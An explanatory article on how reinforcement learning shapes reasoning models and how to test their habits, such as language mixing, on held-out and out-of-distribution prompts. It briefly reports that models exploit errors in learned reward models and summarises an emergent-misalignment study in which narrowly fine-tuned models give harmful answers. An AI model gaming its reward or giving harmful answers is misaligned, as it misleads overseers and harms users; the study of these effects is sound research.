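# Testing reasoning models outside their training distribution: what held-out prompts show about behaviour learned by reinforcement learning

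## How reinforcement learning changes reasoning, and what a held-out test can claim

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought or reasoning trace, before it gives an answer. OpenAI's o1 (2024) made such models widely known, but OpenAI published neither its traces nor its training recipe (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*). Outside researchers could study a reasoning model more closely after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 with its weights, a description of its training and readable traces.

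These traces contain some behaviours that nobody demonstrated to the model, such as switching languages halfway through a sentence. To find out whether such a behaviour persists beyond the training questions, researchers run the model on held-out prompts, which the developers did not use in training. The interpretation of the result depends a good deal on what the training rewarded.

### From next-word prediction to rewarded answers

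Training begins with pretraining, in which developers adjust the model to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained model behind DeepSeek-R1, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly Chinese and English. A pretrained model will already produce a chain of thought if the prompt asks it to think step by step. However, Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) caution in *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* that these steps may be a plausible explanation produced after the fact rather than a record of how the model reached its answer.

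In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with finished responses and train the model to imitate the responses token by token. The model learns their form as well as their content. If every example reasons in short English paragraphs, the model will tend to do the same.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no worked solutions. Developers supply a question and an automatic check on the final answer, such as a comparison with the known result of a maths problem. The model then generates complete responses, called rollouts, and training makes those that pass the check more probable. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) formalises the difference between SFT and RLVR. SFT fits the model to a target distribution over chains of thought and answers together, whereas RLVR maximises the probability of the correct answer,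 summed over every chain of thought that might precede it. RLVR therefore rewards a clear derivation and gibberish equally if both end in the right answer. This is the basis of Sullivan and Koller's theory of language drift, the movement of a model's language away from ordinary human usage.

"Base model" means the model before the training stage under study. It may be a pretrained model or one that has already gone through SFT, so a comparison "with the base model" is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which one was used.

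### One group of answers through GRPO

The usual algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and DeepSeek used again for R1. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) still computes its central quantity, the advantage, in the same way. For each question the model samples a group of G responses, the check gives each response a reward r, and the advantage of response i is

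A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

that is, its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of responses with a negative one.

DeepSeek sampled 16 responses per question. Suppose 4 are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the other 12 receive 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct response then gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. If only one response were correct, its advantage would be +3.87, against −0.26 for each wrong one, so a rare success changes the model more than a common one. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, which is why *Reasoning Curriculum*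 (2025) filters out such groups.

The model generates a response token by token, but the reward applies to the whole response. *DeepSeekMath* gives every token the advantage of the response it belongs to. If a correct response of 3,000 tokens has an advantage of +1.73, every token gets +1.73, whether it belongs to the decisive step, a false start that the model later abandoned, or a stray Chinese word in an English sentence. Because the reward depends only on the final answer, it doesn't distinguish between different ways of reaching that answer. *DeepSeekMath* also tried finer supervision, using a trained reward model to score each reasoning step. DeepSeek chose not to use such models for R1's reasoning tasks because it had found that in large training runs, the model being trained learns to exploit their errors.

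GRPO favours a habit when the responses that show it are correct more often than the others in the group. The same habit will usually occur in both correct and wrong responses, and the update promotes it in the former and pushes it down in the latter. Suppose that 4 responses in the earlier group of 16 mix languages, 2 of them correct, and that 2 of the 12 unmixed responses are correct. As a rough tally, the advantages of the mixed responses add up to +2.31 and those of the unmixed ones to −2.31, so the update favours mixing. If 1 of the 4 mixed responses and 3 of the 12 unmixed ones had been correct, both sums would have been zero. A habit can be associated with success without contributing to it. Longer attempts, for example, might be both more often correct and more often mixed. In a group of 16, such associations will also arise by chance.

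DeepSeek's training objective for GRPO also includes a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model. In principle, this limits changes in style as well as substance. In the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, R1's experimental forerunner, the penalty had a coefficient of only 0.001. The team also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training every 400 steps, so the penalty compared the model with the original base model only for the first 400 steps. *Reasoning Curriculum* and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* omit the penalty.

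### Language mixing in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is an early example of what this freedom can produce. DeepSeek skipped SFT and applied GRPO directly to the pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base. The prompt template asked for a reasoning process and then an answer, each in its own tags, and the model was rewarded for answering correctly and using the tags. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report, states that accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The traces grew longer and were often hard to read, and some mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek suspected that the mixing arose because the base model was trained mostly on Chinese and English text.

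For the released model, R1, the company added SFT on cleaned-up traces and a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. It tested this reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Language consistency decayed during reinforcement learning without the reward and held steady with it. The reward also slightly lowered coding scores, with no clear change in mathematics. However, the smaller model had already learned from examples of long reasoning, so the experiment does not quite match R1-Zero's situation.

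How much did R1-Zero actually mix? Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, gave several models the 500 maths problems of the MATH500 benchmark in Chinese and English versions and counted the responses that contained at least one switch, ignoring formulas. These are their figures for the Chinese prompts:

| Model | Last main training stage | Responses with a switch |
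|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT and human feedback | 8.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | RLVR | 77.4% |
| QwQ-32B | RLVR | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | Pretraining | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | SFT and human feedback | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | SFT and RLVR | 27.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that RLVR is the critical stage. The Qwen results fit this conclusion well, but the DeepSeek results fit it badly. R1-Zero, the only model in the table known to have had reinforcement learning and no SFT, mixed languages less often than its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. It also mixed them less often than R1, which DeepSeek had trained to stop mixing. Li and colleagues set DeepSeek-V3-Base aside because it rambles and fails to end its responses. They suggest that R1-Zero's low count may come from their greedy decoding, which always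 picks the most probable next token, whereas DeepSeek sampled tokens according to their probabilities during training.

The better evidence comes from checkpoints of a single training run, Tina-Open-RS1. Language mixing increased step by step during the run, and within groups of responses to the same question, the mixed responses scored higher than the monolingual ones. Under GRPO, that difference in scores is enough to make mixing more frequent, whatever the reason for it.

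### Held out, and out of distribution

A held-out prompt is one that the developers did not use in training, though it may closely resemble prompts they did use. An out-of-distribution (OOD) prompt is a held-out prompt that differs from the training prompts in a stated way, such as length, difficulty, subject or format.

A held-out question can still closely resemble the training data, as AIME 2024 shows. DeepSeek took its maths prompts for reinforcement learning only from competitions before 2023, and it removed training text that shared a ten-token sequence with a test question. An AIME 2024 problem is therefore held out, or very nearly so (DeepSeek concedes that this kind of filter misses paraphrases). But it is a short competition problem with a single number as its answer, and the training set contained 26,000 maths questions from exams and competitions, ranging from regional contests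 to international olympiads. The test problem does not differ from that set in any obvious way. If the model shows an odd habit on it, we can infer little more than that the habit is not tied to memorised questions.

Translating the same problem into Hindi moves it outside the training distribution in an identifiable way, because every question in DeepSeek's reinforcement learning data was in Chinese or English. The shift matters because R1 may reason and even reply in English when the query is in a third language, as Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) warn in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the journal version of the report. DeepSeek also left proofs out of the maths set because it had no reliable way to check them, so a request for a proof would be another identifiable shift.

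A claim that a benchmark is out of domain also needs to name the training stage. *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions related to two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, for reinforcement learning, and treated every other benchmark as out of domain. But those questions were selected from a larger set already used to train the model during supervised fine-tuning. A benchmark could therefore be outside the distribution of the reinforcement learning prompts but well within that of the fine-tuning data.

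### Four meanings of "absent from training"

Researchers often describe a surprising behaviour as absent from training. The phrase can mean at least four things, which call for different evidence.

It may mean that no training prompt asked for the behaviour or showed it. This is the easiest meaning to establish for anyone who has the prompts, but the least informative, since RLVR prompts normally contain only a question and some formatting instructions. R1-Zero's template, for example, did not mention language.

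A behaviour is absent from the demonstrations if no SFT example displayed it. This is true of every R1-Zero behaviour, because R1-Zero had no SFT stage. For R1, DeepSeek filtered mixed-language traces out of the roughly 600,000 reasoning examples in the main SFT set and penalised mixing during reinforcement learning, yet Li and colleagues found a language switch in 27.1% of R1's responses to Chinese prompts. Part of this discrepancy may come from different definitions of mixing. Li and colleagues counted even a single English technical term in a Chinese sentence, and only 0.38% of R1's tokens in those responses were in the other language, so a looser filter could have let similar text into the SFT set. A behaviour absent from the SFT data could also have come from pretraining. DeepSeek says that the web pages in its pretraining data included many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and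 that the base model had been trained on a good deal of reasoning text before fine-tuning.

The behaviour may also never have occurred in a rewarded rollout, that is, a response that passed the check. Establishing this requires the saved rollouts from the whole run, so outside researchers can rarely claim it for a released model. For R1, even the training data are unavailable to them, as Marjanović and colleagues note.

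Last, the behaviour may have been absent from the base model's output, which can only mean that it was too rare to show up. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that a language model gives every possible response some probability above zero, unless the sampling settings cut off the unlikely ones. If a response of a certain kind has probability s, the chance of seeing at least one in n samples is 1 − (1 − s)^n. A researcher may therefore honestly report never seeing a behaviour in the base model that came up many times in training. For example, a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 responses has a 2% chance of appearing in a test of 200. R1-Zero's training run lasted 10,400 steps with 512 rollouts each, or about 5.3 million responses, and at the same rate the behaviour would have turned up about 530 times.

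GRPO can directly reinforce only behaviour that the model has sampled in a rollout. That behaviour may have been rare in the base model, because rollouts come from the current version of the model, and each small change alters what the next version is likely to produce. In R1-Zero, the word "wait", as a signal to reconsider, was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000.

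A strange format that appears only on out-of-distribution prompts may not have developed from anything rewarded in training. All of a model's outputs depend on the same weights, so training on one kind of response can change others that the model never sampled during training. Lowering the probability of wrong responses also necessarily raises the probability of something else. The format could therefore be a side effect of training, or something the base model would have produced on those prompts anyway.

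### What a test can claim

Researchers can use a count of some behaviour on held-out prompts to make claims of very different strength. Each claim can be wrong, and for each there is a comparison that would show the error.

| Claim | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| The behaviour occurs on new prompts | On prompts screened for near-copies of training questions, the behaviour rate (the share of responses that show the behaviour) is no higher than the detection method's rate of false alarms |
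| It persists under a named shift | On matched prompts with and without the shift, the rate collapses where the shift is present |
| It was not in the base model | The base model shows it on the same prompts, with the same sampling settings and number of samples |
| Reinforcement learning caused it | A control run from the same base model, without the reward for correct answers, shows the same rise |
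| It helps produce the answer | Accuracy holds up when researchers block or remove the behaviour |
| It will occur in real use | The behaviour is missing from a fair sample of real requests, run under the settings that users get |

The claims are ordered roughly from those that need the least evidence to those that need the most, but one claim does not necessarily imply the next or the previous one. A habit might help the model reach its answers even if it was inherited unchanged from pretraining, and a habit that reinforcement learning certainly caused might be useless.

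Language mixing shows how quickly the claims come apart. It occurs on new problems, since MATH500 responses contain it. Whether it persists depends on the shift: QwQ-32B-Preview mixed languages in 77.4% of its responses to the Chinese prompts and in 0.6% of its responses to the same problems in English. Someone who had tested only in English would have reported that the model hardly does it. And the claim that the behaviour was not in the base model is simply false for this family, because Qwen2.5-32B already mixed in 14.8% of its responses. The most one can say is that mixing became more frequent, a change known as behaviour sharpening. (For correct answers, the same question about the base model usually takes the form of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct.)

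It is harder to show that reinforcement learning caused a behaviour. Comparing a released model with its pretrained ancestor measures the combined effect of all the training in between, which for R1 included two rounds of SFT and two of reinforcement learning. A single training run can also mislead. *DeepSeek-R1* presents the sudden rise of "wait" as a sign of the model's own development under reinforcement learning. But at step 8,200, close to when the word's use rose sharply, the team doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, a change the paper credits with a jump in both length and accuracy. The model may have used "wait" more often because it had more room to reconsider. The published curve cannot separate the two explanations, but a second run with the old limit could.

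Li and colleagues tested whether language mixing is useful by blocking QwQ-32B-Preview from producing English tokens. On the Chinese MATH500 prompts, accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points (p = 0.0017), but on fill-in problems from the Chinese college entrance examination, it improved. So mixing helps on some problems and hurts on others, at least for this model. The fall on MATH500 may not reflect the value of English, however, because blocking a model's preferred next token may itself cause errors. Across many models, *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) found in more than 80,000 traces that semantically accurate switching correlated with correct answers and dense switching with wrong ones.

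MATH500 problems are very different from what most people send to a chatbot, and the rates above may change with the decoding method alone if Li and colleagues are right about why their count for R1-Zero was so low. The warning about queries in languages other than English and Chinese is more relevant to real use, because users do make such requests, but the warning is only that R1 "might" answer them in English. Measuring how often it does would require running R1 with its ordinary settings on a sample of these requests.

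## Choosing prompts that lie outside the training distribution

The simplest way to get held-out prompts is to set aside a random part of the data before training, but these prompts have the same authors, subjects, style of wording and range of difficulty as the training prompts. As with AIME 2024, an unusual behaviour that appears on them may not appear when the subject or format changes.

### The Oracle Performance Gap

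Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, measured how little a random split can reveal about reinforcement learning. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training split and another on its test split, then scored both on the test split. They call the second copy the oracle, because it has already seen the exam. The Oracle Performance Gap (OPG) is the oracle's advantage as a share of its own score:

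OPG = (P_oracle − P_train) / P_oracle

P_oracle and P_train are the test accuracies of the oracle and of the copy trained on the training split. A large gap between them means training on the test questions raises accuracy substantially.

Chen and colleagues compared six variants of each of two instruction-tuned base models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These are the results for the 7B model on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems:

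| Variant | Accuracy on the test split |
|---|---|
| Base model, no further training | 68.80% |
| SFT on the training split, answers only | 23.60% |
| SFT on the training split, with reasoning traces from a teacher model | 42.00% |
| SFT on the test split | 64.20% |
| Reinforcement learning on the training split | 74.04% |
| Reinforcement learning on the test split | 74.00% |

For reinforcement learning, the gap is −0.05%, so training on the test questions brought no advantage. Across three other benchmarks and both model sizes, the gap stayed between −0.77% and 1.07%. Even a tenth of the MATH training split was enough to bring the 7B model to 73.64%.

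Chen and colleagues report a gap of 34.58% for SFT on MATH, which they present as the normal drop in performance on unseen questions. This figure comes from the run with reasoning traces, calculated as (64.20 − 42.00) / 64.20. The answers-only run would give 63.2%. Neither figure is a good baseline, because every SFT variant did worse than the model before SFT, including the oracle that had trained on the test questions. On HeadQA, a set of Spanish medical exam questions, the reported SFT oracle scores match the scores before SFT to two decimal places at both model sizes, which looks like a copying error.

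A near-zero gap between a model trained on the training split and one trained on the test split could reflect a weak benchmark or real generalisation. Chen and colleagues favour the first explanation, arguing that the test split is redundant. However, their oracle, trained on the test questions by reinforcement learning for five epochs, still got 26% of them wrong, so it had evidently not memorised them. A reward for the final answer carries little information about any one question. Both models may have learned the same general skill, which carried over in full to new questions of the same kind.

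Contamination is another possible explanation. If the model had seen both splits during pretraining, neither would be new to it. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed the rest word for word in 21.2% of cases. Llama3.1-8B did so in only 3.8% of cases, yet Chen and colleagues also found a gap of only 0.16% on MATH for the closely related Llama-3-8B. Contamination is therefore probably not the main reason. The gap cannot be used to distinguish redundancy from generalisation, but either way the test split contains little that the training split lacks, so a researcher who wants to know how far a behaviour carries needs prompts from another source.

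### Kinds of shift

Going beyond a random split requires deciding how the new prompts should differ from the training prompts. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a mathematics benchmark around three such differences. Exploratory problems are more complex instances of a familiar type, compositional problems combine skills that the model learned separately, and transformative problems look familiar but need a different method. The researchers used forty problem generators to control what went into the training and test sets. For each type of difference, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 problems, then tested it both on problems like those in training and on problems that differed in the chosen way. The benchmark's three categories don't cover changes of subject, prompt format or trigger, which matter at least as much for studying reasoning formats.

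Test prompts can be harder than those used in training. In one exploratory pair from *OMEGA*, the model counts the rectangles in a regular octagon during training and in a dodecagon at test. Sun and colleagues trained on complexity levels 1 and 2 and tested on higher levels. On Zebra Logic puzzles, accuracy rose from 30% to 91% at the training levels and reached 83% on harder problems. For greatest common divisors, accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3%, whether training covered levels 1–2 or 1–4. Harder prompts can show whether a habit persists once the model begins to fail, or appears only then.

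Chen and colleagues also tested difficulty, and their results show why the hard problems must be new. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort MATH problems into five levels and trained a separate specialist on each. On these training problems, the 7B specialists had nearly identical average scores, from 78.6% to 80.1%, but on level 5 the level-5 specialist scored 64% and the level-1 specialist 52%. Chen and colleagues conclude that averages hide real differences in ability, but the level-5 specialist had already seen the level-5 questions. On a balanced set of new problems, the model trained on level 5 scored 52.5% at that level, against 50% for both the level-1 model and the original model. Each problem is worth 2.5 points, so the difference is one problem. Transfer was clearer in the 3B model. On new level-5 problems, the original model scored 22.5%, the level-1 model 32.5% and the level-5 model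 47.5%. Even these scores may be too high, because Chen and colleagues chose each model's checkpoint by its score on the same balanced set.

A **longer problem** needs more steps, but no single step has to be harder. Testing on longer problems can reveal whether a model compresses its language as a trace goes on, but the result depends on the range of lengths in training. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to solve systems of arithmetic equations, graded by how much reasoning they require. After training on a mixture of complexities 1 to 10, the model solved 91.6% of problems of complexity 15. A model trained only on complexity 15 solved 52.9% of them. A problem outside a model's training distribution is therefore not necessarily difficult for it. It also helps to distinguish long solutions from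 long prompts, since padding a short problem with irrelevant text lengthens only the prompt.

A prompt can lie outside the training distribution by combining skills that the model learned separately. In one experiment, *OMEGA* trains a model on divisors of whole numbers and, separately, on roots of polynomials, then tests it on the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. Training often improved the separate skills a great deal (accuracy on rotated polygons rose from 13% to 69%), but typically raised accuracy on the combined problems by less than 6 points. Such prompts are useful for studying reasoning formats when the model writes differently for each skill. If it writes algebra in shorthand and geometry in prose, a problem that needs both shows which format it uses, or whether it switches between them.

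The transformative test problems in *OMEGA* need a different method from the training problems. In training, the polynomials have rational roots, which the model can find by trying a short list of candidates. A transformative test problem is x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0, which has no rational root but becomes a quadratic in t⁵ after substituting x = t − 2/t. After reinforcement learning, accuracy on such problems was often 0%. On matrix rank, training raised accuracy by 56 points on matching problems but lowered it by 30 points, from 70%, on the transformative ones. Only one setting showed a notable gain, of 10 points, and from the score alone it would have seemed that the model had learned a new strategy. Sun and colleagues read the traces and found that it still used the old method, which happened to work on some of the simpler variants.

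Changing a rule of mathematics is a more drastic way to make the familiar method fail, and Chen and colleagues did this in their counterfactual test. In one altered problem, the number of divisors of a number is found by adding certain terms rather than multiplying them. Under this rule 12 has 5 divisors, but the model applied the usual rule and answered 6. Accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on altered ones for the 7B model, and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the 3B model. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the models recite rather than reason. But they do not report how the models scored on the altered problems before reinforcement learning, so we cannot tell whether the training made them more rigid.

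Prompts on a new subject show whether a habit is specific to mathematics or part of the model's reasoning in general. The change can be small, such as from algebra to physics, or large, such as from mathematics to inverting strings of letters (discussed under "Comparing accuracy and reasoning strategy on unfamiliar tasks"). Comparisons are difficult because subjects differ in more than content. A legal question, for instance, is usually longer than a maths problem and may have no single right answer. The cleanest test keeps the calculation and changes only the setting, for example by turning a problem about mixing paint into one about diluting a drug.

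**New prompt format.** The same problem can be written as a paragraph, a table or a multiple-choice question, with or without the chat template (the fixed markers that set off the user's message). Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that adding the official chat template substantially lowered the accuracy of the pretrained Qwen2.5 models. When they then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, much of its improvement on MATH-500 only restored the accuracy it had without the template. Behaviour that seems to come from better reasoning may instead come from adjusting to the prompt's format.

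One way to build a held-out prompt is to remove the trigger, a feature of the prompt that regularly accompanied the behaviour in training. For R1-Zero, the trigger might be the prompt template with its tags. The researcher takes ordinary training-like problems, deletes the suspected trigger and changes nothing else. If the behaviour disappears, users who never type the trigger will rarely see it. This test also helps researchers interpret the results of other shifted prompts. If all of those prompts keep the familiar template, a researcher can easily mistake a reaction to the template for a habit that carries over to law or chemistry.

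### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose a model uses shorthand on 40% of short English maths problems and on 5% of long legal questions. The two sets differ in subject, length and type of answer, and any of these could explain the lower rate. To separate them, the researcher needs prompts such as maths problems as long as the legal questions, or legal questions with a single checkable answer. It is easier to start with problems like those used in training and change one feature at a time.

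Making problems harder usually also makes responses longer, and a longer response has more opportunities to contain any given oddity. If a model switches language in one sentence out of every 1,000, whatever the prompt, a response of 100 sentences will contain at least one switch with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. For 300 sentences, the probability is about 26%. The share of responses containing a switch nearly triples, although the model's tendency to switch in any given sentence has not changed. The researcher can't hold response length fixed here, but can report the number of switches per 1,000 sentences alongside the share of responses that contain one.

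A control set consists of new prompts that resemble the training prompts in every respect the researcher can identify. The researcher has to run it alongside the shifted sets, with the same decoding settings and response length limit. A rate from a published paper is a poor substitute, because the count of language mixing may depend heavily on the decoding method. The control also shows whether the behaviour is common enough on training-like prompts for the test to work. If it is already rare there, its absence from legal questions can't show whether the subject had an effect.

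Combining two or more changes is worthwhile once their separate effects are known, because their joint effect may be quite different from the sum. A model might keep a habit when only the subject or only the format is new, but lose it when both are new and nothing in the prompt resembles training.

### Measuring distance from the training data

Hand-made shifts let everyone see what changed. They are less helpful for comparing different kinds of shift, or for sorting thousands of real requests by how unusual they would be for the model. Those tasks require a numerical measure of distance from the training distribution.

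The usual starting point is a text embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Chen and colleagues embedded 44,785 problems and grouped them into three clusters. From one cluster they took the 2,000 problems closest to its centre as a deliberately narrow training set. They then sorted all the remaining problems by their distance from the centre of this training set, divided them into five equal bins and sampled 80 problems from each. These are the changes in accuracy, compared with the untouched model, after reinforcement learning on the narrow set:

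| Model | Nearest bin | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

The steady decline in both models is good evidence that training helps less as prompts get further from the training distribution. The evidence that training hurts performance far from that distribution is much weaker, since a loss of 2.5 points is two problems out of 80. Chen and colleagues nevertheless call this loss a performance inversion.

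Text embeddings mostly capture a problem's topic, so they are likely to miss *OMEGA*'s transformative shifts, where two polynomial equations look almost the same but need different methods. A distance computed from the base model's activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes a prompt) might do better, because it reflects how that model represents the prompt.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used such a measure to predict how far a learned behaviour would spread. Emergent misalignment is the finding that a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful material, such as insecure code, may also give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The team started from 2,000 prompts that people had sent to Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots, and kept the 822 that a model with instructions to be evil had answered harmfully. For each prompt x,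 they recorded the activations h(x) of the base model, meaning here the chat model before harmful fine-tuning, at the last token of the prompt. The distance from training is then

d(x) = 1 − cos(h(x), μ)

where μ is the average activation over the training prompts and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. After fine-tuning, GPT-5.4 scored the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 100. The team sorted the prompts by distance, put them into bins of at most 20 and compared the average scores of the bins.

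The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the answer tended to be. The average Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training set. It was −0.07 for the same models without harmful fine-tuning, so the prompts alone don't explain the pattern. Format also contributed to the effect. Rewriting harmful advice as code, or insecure code as advice, while keeping the content reduced the rate of misalignment after training by 52.5% on average.

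Researchers have several reasons to be cautious about applying this measure to reasoning formats. Averaging over bins removes much of the variation between individual prompts, so distance will predict a single answer less well than −0.73 suggests. For three of the four training sets (all but insecure code), the nearby prompts were also more open-ended, which may itself make harmful answers more likely. Finally, Li, Dai and colleagues used only SFT and left reinforcement learning for future work, so researchers still have to test whether a shorthand that arose under RLVR also fades with activation distance.

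The measure also failed for small changes in wording. The team took eight questions and either paraphrased them or added a few random tokens at the end. Distance was then almost unrelated to harmfulness, with correlations between −0.23 and +0.07. Yet the added tokens had a large effect, with an average spread in harmfulness between versions of the same question of 51 to 74 points, depending on the model. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores predicted these changes better (correlations of 0.33 to 0.75), but it can't be computed before training because it requires those scores. Tests of a shift should therefore use several wordings of each prompt, since an apparent effect of removing a trigger could otherwise be the effect of removing any few words.

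If a model is trained on mathematics, code and logic puzzles, the average μ of all its training prompts may lie between the three groups and close to none of them. It is then more sensible to measure a prompt's distance to the nearest training prompts, or to the nearest cluster.

### When the training data are secret

All of this assumes that the researcher has the training prompts, which only the developer has for most released models. An outside researcher can still find prompts that are new to the model, but cannot prove that they differ from its training data in a particular way.

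The most direct method is to use problems published after the model. Wu, Zhang and colleagues checked how much difference this makes by cutting off problems after 60% of their text and counting how often a pretrained model reproduced the rest exactly:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
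| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two newest benchmarks appear to be absent from Qwen's training data. Given the first 80% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 16.7% of the AIME 2025 problems and Llama completed 10%. The comparison with Llama matters because a model can guess some endings without having seen the problems before.

Another option is to generate problems. RandomCalculation, by the same team, builds arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps from random numbers, so each problem is almost certainly new and its length is known. Random rewards during reinforcement learning markedly improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, but on RandomCalculation only correct rewards gave steady gains. A generated problem can still be of a very familiar type.

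A researcher who wants to use existing prompts needs to know whether the model saw them during RLVR. Asking the model to complete truncated problems will not settle this, because that test detects text the model learned to reproduce, and RLVR does not train a model to reproduce its prompts. The usual detectors of training data, which look for text to which the model assigns an unusually high probability, fail for much the same reason. In a case study in *From Representation to Readout* (2026), deliberate RLVR training on MATH-500 left little signal for these detectors to find.

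Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, propose looking at the variety of the responses instead. They found that RLVR makes a model's responses to a given prompt more alike, and that the effect is stronger for prompts it trained on. Their test, Min-kNN Distance, works as follows:

1. Sample 32 responses to the prompt.
2. For each pair, count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one response into the other, and divide by the length of the longer one.
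3. For each response, keep the distance to its nearest neighbour.
4. Average the ten smallest of these distances. A low average suggests that the prompt was in the RLVR data.

The test needs neither the base model nor token probabilities. Across eight models, its AUC averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.57 to 0.80. AUC is the chance that the test ranks a randomly chosen prompt seen in training as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unseen one, so guessing would give 0.5. The best competing method averaged 0.60. Paraphrasing the prompts barely changed the test's AUC, which went from 0.72 to 0.71. In a model trained on both mathematics and code, the AUC was 0.80 for mathematics and 0.69 for code.

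These figures may be somewhat too high. For the four publicly released models, the seen prompts came from the training sets and the unseen ones from other collections, including AIME and MATH-500. The two groups may differ in difficulty or style, which could also affect how varied the responses are. In the four controlled cases, where both groups contained the same kind of prompt, the average AUC was 0.68.

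Access to a model's internals does not reliably show which prompts it saw in training, either. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) compares activations for original and altered versions of each question. At a threshold that falsely flags 5% of unseen prompts, this method alone caught 46% of the seen prompts for one released model, 19% for another and 4% for a third. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compares the model with its checkpoint from before RLVR, but the signal is weak for prompts that the checkpoint already handled well.

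Suppose that 20 of 200 candidate prompts were in the training data. Even at the best of the *LaRA* rates, the detector would remove about 9 of those 20, along with 9 of the 180 unseen prompts. The share of seen prompts would fall from 10% to about 6%.

Min-kNN can also bias research on reasoning formats, because a model with a rigid format tends to give similar responses to many prompts, including new ones. A researcher who discards every prompt with similar responses may discard the prompts on which the format appears, and so underestimate how often it appears. It is safer to choose prompts by date or generate new ones, and to use Min-kNN only to compare results with and without the prompts it flags.

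### A small design for a model trained on mathematics

Suppose a developer has trained an instruction-tuned model with RLVR on 5,000 English word problems about shopping and travel. Each problem takes two to six steps, uses two-digit numbers, and ends with an instruction to put the answer in a box. During training, the model began replacing sentences with arrows and abbreviations. A researcher wants to know where else it does this.

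The researcher writes a set of new seed problems in the style of the training data and makes one altered version of each for every shift:

| Prompt set | Change to the seed problem |
|---|---|
| Control | None |
| Reworded | Several paraphrases with the same facts and numbers |
| Harder | Four-digit numbers, with the same number of steps |
| Longer | Twelve steps, with two-digit numbers |
| New combination | Percentages and unit conversion together, which training only had separately |
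| New method | Savings that grow weekly, totalled over 6,000 weeks instead of six, so that a formula must replace repeated addition |
| New subject | The same calculation, set in a hospital pharmacy |
| New format | The same facts in a table, with the same question |
| Trigger removed | No instruction about the box |

Because the versions come from the same seeds, the researcher can compare the traces problem by problem. A short program computes the answers, and a second person checks that each altered problem is clear and solvable. The researcher then searches the training data for near-copies and measures how far each set is from the nearest training prompts. The pharmacy problems should be farther away than the control. If they aren't, the change of subject was too slight. The distance means little for the removed instruction, because such measures handle small changes in wording badly.

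The prompts should be final before anyone reads the model's responses to them, since it is tempting to drop the sets where nothing interesting happens. The section "How many prompts, samples and training runs are needed" covers how many seeds to write.

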